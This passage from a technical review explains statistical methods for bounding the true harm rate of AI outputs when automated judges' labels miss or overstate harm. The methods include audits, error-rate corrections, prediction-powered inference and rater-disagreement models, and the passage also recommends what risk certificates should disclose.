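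A person without medical expertise checked the labels on a sample of free-form answers and agreed with the automated judge 96.5% of the time. In most disagreements, the judge had rejected an answer that the person accepted, which suggests that the labels are somewhat strict. But no clinician reviewed the labels, and an answer that sounds right to a layperson and a language model can still be medically wrong.

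The main analysis counts all errors equally. A supplementary analysis weights errors by harm, using severity levels that a language model drafted and the researchers reviewed, again without a clinician. The weighted loss may therefore look closer to the intended harm while adding more judgements that no clinician has checked.

Even the unweighted loss was hard to certify. With about 1,000 labelled questions from one benchmark and a 20% limit, the best ready-made confidence score certified 11.5% of answers across the five models. Training a score on half of the labels raised the share to 37.6%. With a 10% limit, no certificate covered all five models together, and with a 5% limit the researchers obtained none, even for single models. A separate limit for severe errors would have to be certified with even fewer labels.

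The loss also doesn't depend on whether a model used the image, so a model that guesses a diagnosis from the wording of the question has a loss of 0 if the guess is right. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced medical images with unrelated photographs, some answers didn't change. None of the trained confidence scores was lower for those answers, although they were correct less often.

Mistakes in severity labels can undo the protection of a separate limit. Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned wrong roles to some fields, so a recipient field could get the loose threshold meant for message text. Violations in destination fields rose to 1.9% when 10% of the roles were wrong and to 4.5% when 30% were wrong.

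The error rate in a clinical certificate leaves out severe cases that are labelled harmless. Suppose a calibration set has 300 images labelled as melanoma, and the system sends three of those patients to routine follow-up, an error rate of 1%. Another 20 images show melanomas that the reference labels call harmless moles, and the system sends all 20 of those patients to routine follow-up too. The true error rate is 23 in 320, or 7.2%. Collecting more images labelled as melanoma wouldn't reveal the 20 additional errors, because they are among the images labelled harmless, so an audit has to sample those images too.

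## Methods for measuring and correcting the gap

The most direct way to find harm that the labels miss is to check the outputs labelled harmless. With a few hundred careful checks, an operator can turn a bound on the declared loss into a bound on harm. Other methods use such checks to correct the labels statistically, which can save some human effort but requires stronger assumptions.

### Auditing accepted outputs labelled harmless

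Suppose a certificate limits the declared risk to $U$. Harmful outputs that the evaluator flagged then make up at most a share $U$ of accepted outputs. To limit the rest, reviewers recheck a random sample of the accepted outputs labelled harmless. The binomial bound turns their count into an upper limit $V$ on the hidden-harm share, and the harm rate $h$ satisfies

$$h\le U+(1-U)\,V .$$

The error probabilities add up, so two limits that each hold with 95% probability give a bound on harm that holds with at least 90% probability. The table shows the result for $U = 8\%$.

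| Outputs rechecked | Harmful ones found | V | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.95% | 10.7% |
| 137 | 0 | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| 217 | 1 | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

A clean audit therefore needs at least 137 outputs to support a 10% limit on harm, so 100 is too few.

The reviewers don't have to apply the evaluator's rule, because the formula holds for any yes-or-no label and any yes-or-no harm. For example, the evaluator can look for unsupported claims while the reviewers check whether the dose is right. Such an audit covers both the evaluator's mistakes and the harm that the declared loss leaves out by design, which few other methods do with so little effort.

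The audit must be a random sample of outputs accepted at the final threshold, and the operator must fix its size in advance. An operator who keeps checking until the bound looks good, or who tightens the threshold after a bad audit and tries again, must divide the permitted error probability among the attempts. Reviewers can also miss harm. If they overlook a third of the hidden harm, the true limit is $V$ divided by two thirds, which raises the bound in the fourth row from 8.9% to 9.4%.

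The formula's main drawback is that it counts every flagged output as harmful. For the evaluator in the earlier example, which flagged 80 of 1,000 accepted outputs when 119 were harmful, $U$ is 9.6%. An audit of 300 outputs labelled harmless would find about 16 harmful ones, so $V$ would be 8.0% and the bound would be 16.8%, compared with a true rate of 11.9%. Rechecking 300 accepted outputs chosen at random, whatever their labels, would find about 36 harmful ones and give a tighter bound of 14.8% with the same 90% probability.

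The audit gives a tighter bound than the random recheck when the evaluator catches nearly all harm. If 8% of outputs are harmful and the evaluator flags all of them, a random recheck of 300 outputs gives an upper bound of about 10.4%, compared with 8.9% for the audit. If the evaluator raises many false alarms, however, the random recheck is tighter. In Gurram's receipt study, for instance, the audit bound could never have fallen below 9%, while the random recheck put the error rate at 4.8% or less.

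### Correcting for known error rates

An operator who knows the evaluator's miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$ among accepted outputs can subtract the false alarms as well. Solving the earlier formula for the declared risk $d$ gives

$$h=\frac{d-f}{1-m-f}.$$

In the 1,000-output example, $d$ is 8.0%, $m$ is 40.3% and $f$ is 1.02%, so the corrected rate is 6.98% divided by 0.586, or 11.9%, which matches the true rate. The correction needs no new human labels once the two error rates are known, but it magnifies errors in the false-alarm rate. In this example, an error of one percentage point in that rate shifts the answer by about 1.5 points, while the same error in the miss rate shifts it by only 0.2.

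With a weak judge, the correction becomes almost useless. Suppose a judge misses 60% of harmful outputs and flags 30% of harmless ones. If 12% of the outputs are harmful, it flags 31.2% of them. The corrected harm rate then depends on the false-alarm rate that the operator assumes:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|
| 29% | 20% |
| 30% (the true value) | 12% |
| 31% | 2% |
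| 32% | −10% |

Reducing the standard error of this false-alarm rate to one percentage point would take about 2,100 harmless outputs with reference labels. An operator with that many reference labels could measure harm directly by counting the outputs labeled harmful.

#### A test that allows for estimated rates

In practice, the operator estimates both rates from a small sample with human labels, and the test has to allow for the uncertainty. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a way to do this. They start from the hypothesis that the true harm rate is at least α. If so, the judge flags at least a share

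$$\alpha'=f+(1-m-f)\,\alpha$$

of outputs. The test rejects the hypothesis, and so certifies the system, if the judge flags clearly less than this. The cutoff is

$$c=\hat\alpha'-z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\alpha'(1-\hat\alpha')}{n_J}+\alpha^2\,\frac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n_0}} ,$$

where hats mark estimates, $n_J$ is the number of outputs with judge labels, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the human-labelled sample. For a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a system, $z$ is 1.645. The first term under the root allows for chance in the judge's labels, and the other two allow for chance in the estimated error rates.

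Suppose a system has a true harm rate of 5% and the operator wants to certify that the rate is at most 10%. The judge has a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it labels 10,000 outputs. People label 200, of which 10 are harmful. The cutoff is 4.1% and the judge flags about 4.0%, so the system passes only about half the time. Nearly all of the safety margin comes from uncertainty in the miss rate, which is estimated from only ten harmful outputs. If the error rates were known exactly, the cutoff would be 6.5% and the system would pass easily.

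The operator could also ignore the judge and run an ordinary binomial test on the 200 human labels. The test passes if at most 12 outputs are harmful, which happens about four times in five. In this case, using the 10,000 judge labels makes certification less likely.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test beats the human labels alone in large samples:

$$(1-m-f)^2>\frac{1}{h(1-h)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2\,m(1-m)}{h}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{1-h}\right].$$

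In the example, the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 1.19. With the same false-alarm rate, the miss rate would have to fall below about 15%. The condition gets harder to meet as the system gets safer, because a safer system produces fewer harmful outputs for estimating the miss rate.

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the probability of wrongful certification to 5% plus a term that shrinks with the square root of each sample size, multiplied by an unspecified constant. This is weaker than the finite-sample control the abstract describes, and it gives little assurance when the sample contains only ten harmful outputs. If the judge catches all ten, the estimated miss rate is zero and the formula adds no margin for uncertainty, although a judge with a true miss rate of 25% would catch all ten more than one time in twenty. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation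 may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact binomial bounds as a future improvement.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on classifiers for toxic comments and hate speech, and on Alpaca-7B, an older chat model, with a safety dataset. Larger Llama models served as judges. Wrongful certifications stayed at about 5%, and with accurate judges, the method certified safe systems more often than testing with human labels alone did. Prediction-powered inference, which doesn't estimate the two error rates, usually did better still. Feng and colleagues present their test mainly as a diagnostic tool that also shows operators how a judge errs. They add that operators should choose the judge on separate data, because picking the best of several on the same human labels makes its error rates look too low.

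### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates the gap itself. Let $L$ be the evaluator's label and $H$ the reference label. The evaluator labels a large sample of $N$ accepted outputs. On a separate random sample of $n$ accepted outputs, the operator collects both labels and estimates the harm rate by

$$\hat h=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}L_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i-L_i).$$

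The first average is the declared risk. The second estimates missed harm minus false alarms, so the sum is right on average however bad the evaluator is. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H-L)}{n},$$

which is small if the evaluator labels many outputs and seldom disagrees with the reference. If they often disagree, the estimate can be less precise than one from the $n$ reference labels alone.

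The table compares the methods for the evaluator in the 1,000-output example, assuming 200 reference labels and a practically unlimited number of evaluator labels. The method in the last row multiplies the evaluator's labels by 0.84, which minimizes the variance in this case.

| Method | Standard error of the harm rate |
|---|---|
| Counting harm in the 200 reference labels | 2.3 points |
| Correcting with error rates estimated from them | 2.3 points |
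| Prediction-powered inference | 1.7 points |
| The same with the best weighting | 1.6 points |

The error-rate correction gains nothing here because it uses the 200 labels only to estimate the evaluator's error rates and ignores how many of the labeled items are harmful. With the same 200 labels, prediction-powered inference gives an estimate about as precise as 378 labels would give on their own.

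#### Choosing a threshold with both kinds of label

A certificate needs an upper bound as well as an estimate. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) gives two such bounds. The general version divides the evaluator's labels into $n$ equal blocks and adds the average of each block to one of the $n$ differences $H_i-L_i$. The resulting $n$ sums are independent and have the right mean, so standard bounds apply. However, the exact binomial bound does not apply, because the sums can lie between −1 and 2 even when the loss is binary.

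The version for yes-or-no losses drops the false alarms:

$$h\le P(L=1)+P(H=1,\,L=0).$$

Each term is now an ordinary proportion with its own binomial bound, and the error probabilities add. The resulting bound is similar to the audit bound, but its reference labels come from all accepted outputs instead of only those labelled harmless. With 300 reference labels and no missed harm, this bound is 9.0% and the audit bound is 8.9%. The operator can use this bound to test thresholds from strict to loose, as with the ordinary binomial bound.

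They tested both versions on ImageNet photographs, with prediction sets allowed to miss the true label 15% of the time. They filled in the missing labels with the top guess of a classifier that is right about 81% of the time. That guess always fits the classifier's scores at least as well as the true label does, so using it could make a miss count as a success, but not the reverse. Treating these guesses as true labels made the sets too small, as the theory of one-sided errors predicts. Both corrected versions kept the guarantee.

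With few human labels, the binomial version was less conservative than using human labels alone. With several thousand, the general version did best. A shortcut based on the normal approximation was less reliable. With 130 human labels and a permitted failure rate of 10%, it missed the target in 18% of the random splits.

In the second test, a language model read film reviews and stopped early if its verdict was unlikely to change. The loss counted cases where the full text would have given the right answer but the partial text didn't. With 300 human labels and 50,000 machine labels, the general version never stopped early, while the binomial version stopped sooner than the method using only human labels at most points in the text. This advantage disappeared with 4,000 human labels.

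#### Pseudo-labels for generated answers

*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to systems that answer a question or abstain. An answer counts as correct if the reference answer follows from it. People judge this for some answers, and a classifier trained to recognise contradictions supplies "pseudo-labels" for the rest. As with harm labels, the error rate among accepted answers is the share pseudo-labelled wrong, plus missed errors, minus false alarms.

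The method uses the human labels to set the classifier's cutoff so that missed errors stay below a chosen limit. To bound the error rate, it adds this limit to an upper bound on the share of cases pseudo-labelled as wrong, then subtracts a lower bound on the false alarms, which makes the result tighter. If no threshold meets the target, the method returns the best one it finds and the bound it achieved.

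Lee and colleagues tested the method on questions from real web searches, with a 25% error target and 10,000 pseudo-labelled answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73% of the questions, and 16% of its answers were wrong. When answers counted as correct only if they matched the reference exactly, the method couldn't certify the target, and its closest attempts answered 53% to 55% of the questions. It rejected "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton" because the reference gives his full name and words the sentence differently.

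The pseudo-labels modestly reduced the number of human labels needed. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73% of the questions with three quarters of the human labels plus the pseudo-labels, compared with 75% with all of the human labels alone. Alpaca-7B answered 32% and 30%, respectively.

The loss also does not count false claims added to a correct answer, because it requires only that the reference answer follow from the generated one. A long answer that contains the reference and adds a false date therefore has a loss of 0, and more human labelling under the same rule would not change that.

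### How many human labels a judge can save

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a limit on such savings. They consider any method that is right on average and uses a random sample of reference labels plus any number of judge labels. If ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of label, the judge can make each reference label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

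labels. For the evaluator in the 1,000-output example, ρ² is 0.49 and the factor is 1.96. Even a million evaluator labels can't make 200 reference labels worth more than 392.

Their main theorem shows that if a judge agrees with the reference labels no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels. A judge that calls every output harmless illustrates why. When 95% of outputs are harmless, it agrees with the reference 95% of the time but provides no information. A real judge with 95% agreement provides only a little more.

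This is a problem for certificates because accepted outputs are supposed to be mostly harmless. If 2% of accepted outputs are harmful, a judge must agree with the reference on more than 98% of them to more than double the value of human labels, and even that may not be enough. Suppose 5.3% of outputs are harmful and a judge flags 5.3% of outputs at random. It agrees with the reference on 90% of outputs, and its declared risk equals the true rate, but its labels carry no information about which outputs are harmful.

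In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels raised the factor somewhat. The models date from 2024 and earlier. A stronger judge helps only if it improves faster than the systems it judges. Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge makes half as many errors as the evaluated model, the ceiling on the factor is four instead of two.

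Dorner and colleagues also describe ways around the limit. Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce, and some tasks have enough data to train a specialised evaluator. An operator can also sample flagged and unflagged outputs separately, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the 1,000-output example, the best split of 200 reference labels is about 178 unflagged outputs and 22 flagged ones, but the standard error is still 1.6 points, the same as with the best weighting. They likewise found that separate sampling rarely saved more than half of the human labels for leading models.

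### When no reference label is final

All of these methods assume the reference label is correct. Feng and colleagues note that for subjective tasks such as safety, where people disagree, the model may have to estimate the true label.

#### Models of rater error

A common model gives each rater a miss rate and a false-alarm rate and assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, raters make mistakes independently. Three raters can produce eight patterns of yes-or-no votes, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the harm rate and two error rates per rater. As long as every rater does better than chance, the votes determine all seven without reference labels. Two raters aren't enough, because they provide three numbers for five unknowns.

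The independence assumption fails when all raters overlook the same harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted outputs are blatantly harmful, and each rater flags 90% of them. Another 50 are subtly harmful, and each rater flags only 2% of them, the same share as for the 850 harmless ones. The votes on subtly harmful and harmless outputs then look identical, so the model estimates a harm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 10%, while the true values are 15% and 39%. More raters of the same kind wouldn't help, but a specialist with more time might.

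#### Labels under several rules

Sometimes raters disagree without making a mistake, because the rule allows more than one answer. Researchers call this rating indeterminacy. The claim about when to harvest chestnuts was an example, since the passage supports it only on a loose reading. If raters have to choose one label, the operator can't see that they would also have accepted the other. The operator can instead ask them to mark every label they consider reasonable. If 3% of accepted outputs are clearly harmful and another 6% are arguably harmful, the harm rate is between 3% and 9%. Collecting more labels won't narrow this range, though a clearer rule might.

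Operators who have several votes per output can see the effect of the rule without new labels. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 accepted outputs draw no objections, and 40% of experts object to each of the other 100.

| Rule for a harmful label | Declared risk, 3 raters | Declared risk, 5 raters |
|---|---|---|
| All raters object | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Most raters object | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| At least one rater objects | 7.8% | 9.2% |
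| Loss is the share who object | 4.0% | 4.0% |

With a 5% target, the system can pass under three of these rules but fails under the fourth. Every output that any rule in the table counts as harmful has at least one objection, so a certificate for "at least one rater objects" also covers the other rules and needs no correction for multiple tests. However, that rule overcounts harm if raters are careless. When each of five raters flags 2% of harmless outputs at random, the rule labels almost 10% of harmless outputs harmful.

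An operator can also report a range instead of choosing one rule, as Xiang and colleagues did for the surgical videos when three votes left the experts' views uncertain.

#### Adding a term for disagreement

A May 2026 theorem puts the disagreement between labels and harm directly into the bound. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study audits of recommender systems, in which a regulator scores the content that a platform shows to users. A platform can lower its score by rewording harmful posts so that a detector rates them as milder. Their remedy is to group versions with the same meaning and give every version the highest score in its group. Let $M$ be the platform's average score under this rule and $c$ the lowest score of any group labelled harmful. Then

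$$\text{harmful exposure}\le\frac{M}{c}+\Delta ,$$

where Δ is the share of exposure that goes to items whose true harm differs from their group's label. In an invented catalogue of ten items, $c$ is 0.85. A platform with an average score of 0.20 can have at most 23.5% harmful exposure if the labels are right, and 28.5% if Δ is 5%.

For a risk certificate, the same step gives the limit already noted for agreement, which is the declared risk plus the share of wrong labels. In the 1,000-output example, this limit is 13.7%. Counting only missed harm would lower it to 12.8%, so Δ is larger than it needs to be.

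Burnat and Davidson warn against using an average agreement rate to limit Δ, because a platform can concentrate its exposure on the few items with wrong labels. If even one harmful item is labeled harmless, Δ can reach 100%. Accepting outputs by score can have a similar effect without any intent to deceive. If 2% of all outputs have wrong labels and the system accepts a fifth of the outputs, up to 10% of those accepted can have wrong labels.

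They therefore ask the auditor either to check every item in the harmful groups or to limit the probability of error for each item separately. They distinguish three versions of the guarantee: one that always holds, one for expected harm, and one that holds with high probability. The high-probability version doesn't follow from their argument. Suppose a label has a 5% chance of being wrong and the platform shows only that item. There is then a 5% chance that all of the platform's exposure is harmful, whatever confidence level the auditor chose when estimating the 5%. The version for expected harm also fails if the platform learns which labels are wrong before it chooses what to show.

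Their tests don't bear on any of this. They used artificial catalogues in which every label was correct, so Δ was always zero.

#### Checks without any reference labels

An operator with no reference labels can still find evidence that an evaluator is inaccurate. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) asks logically related questions of models that return probabilities. A judge might, for instance, give average probabilities of 30% to "this answer is harmful" and 80% to "this answer is not harmful". The true frequencies add up to 100%, so the two averages must be off by at least 10 points in total, though nobody can tell from the averages alone which one is wrong.

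Kato develops this idea into lower bounds on the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In a preregistered study of four models on two datasets, all seven final bounds were above zero, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. But the method can only show that a model is at least this inaccurate. A judge that consistently gives every harmful answer a 1% chance of being harmful would pass this check, so a bound of zero isn't evidence that the labels are good.

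### What a certificate should disclose

A reader who sees only "risk below 10%" can't apply any of these methods. To estimate the harm rate, the reader needs to know what the evaluator labelled, how it erred on accepted outputs, and how those errors were checked. The table uses invented figures to show what a sufficient disclosure could look like for the hospital assistant.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
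| Intended harm | A patient takes a wrong dose |
| Declared loss | 1 if an answer contains any claim that the retrieved documents don't support, otherwise 0 |
| Evaluator | One automated judge, with its model version and full prompt |
| Guarantee | Declared risk of at most 8% among accepted answers, with 95% probability over calibration sets |
| Acceptance | The system answers 62% of questions, and empty answers count as withheld |
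| Audit | Two pharmacists rechecked the dose in 300 randomly chosen accepted answers labelled harmless and found no errors |
| Bound on harm | 8.9%, with 90% probability, if the pharmacists missed nothing |
| Disagreement | The pharmacists disagreed at first on 4 of the 300 and settled these by discussion |
| Severe cases | 35 calibration answers concerned high-risk drugs, too few for a separate 5% limit |
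| Scope | Questions from adult wards, documents as of 1 September, calibration in the same month |

If people label a random sample of accepted outputs, the operator should also publish the two-by-two table so that other researchers can calculate the prediction-powered estimate.

A panel's individual votes are worth publishing along with the combined label because they let readers apply a stricter rule. Burnat and Davidson recommend that auditors report results under at least one stricter version of their protocol and specify which kind of guarantee their disagreement limit supports. Those who issue risk certificates could follow both recommendations with little extra work.

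The audit result can also go out of date. The judge's error rates may change if the operator changes its model or prompt, and a new acceptance threshold changes which errors get through. After either change, the operator needs a new sample of accepted outputs, even if the declared risk stays the same.
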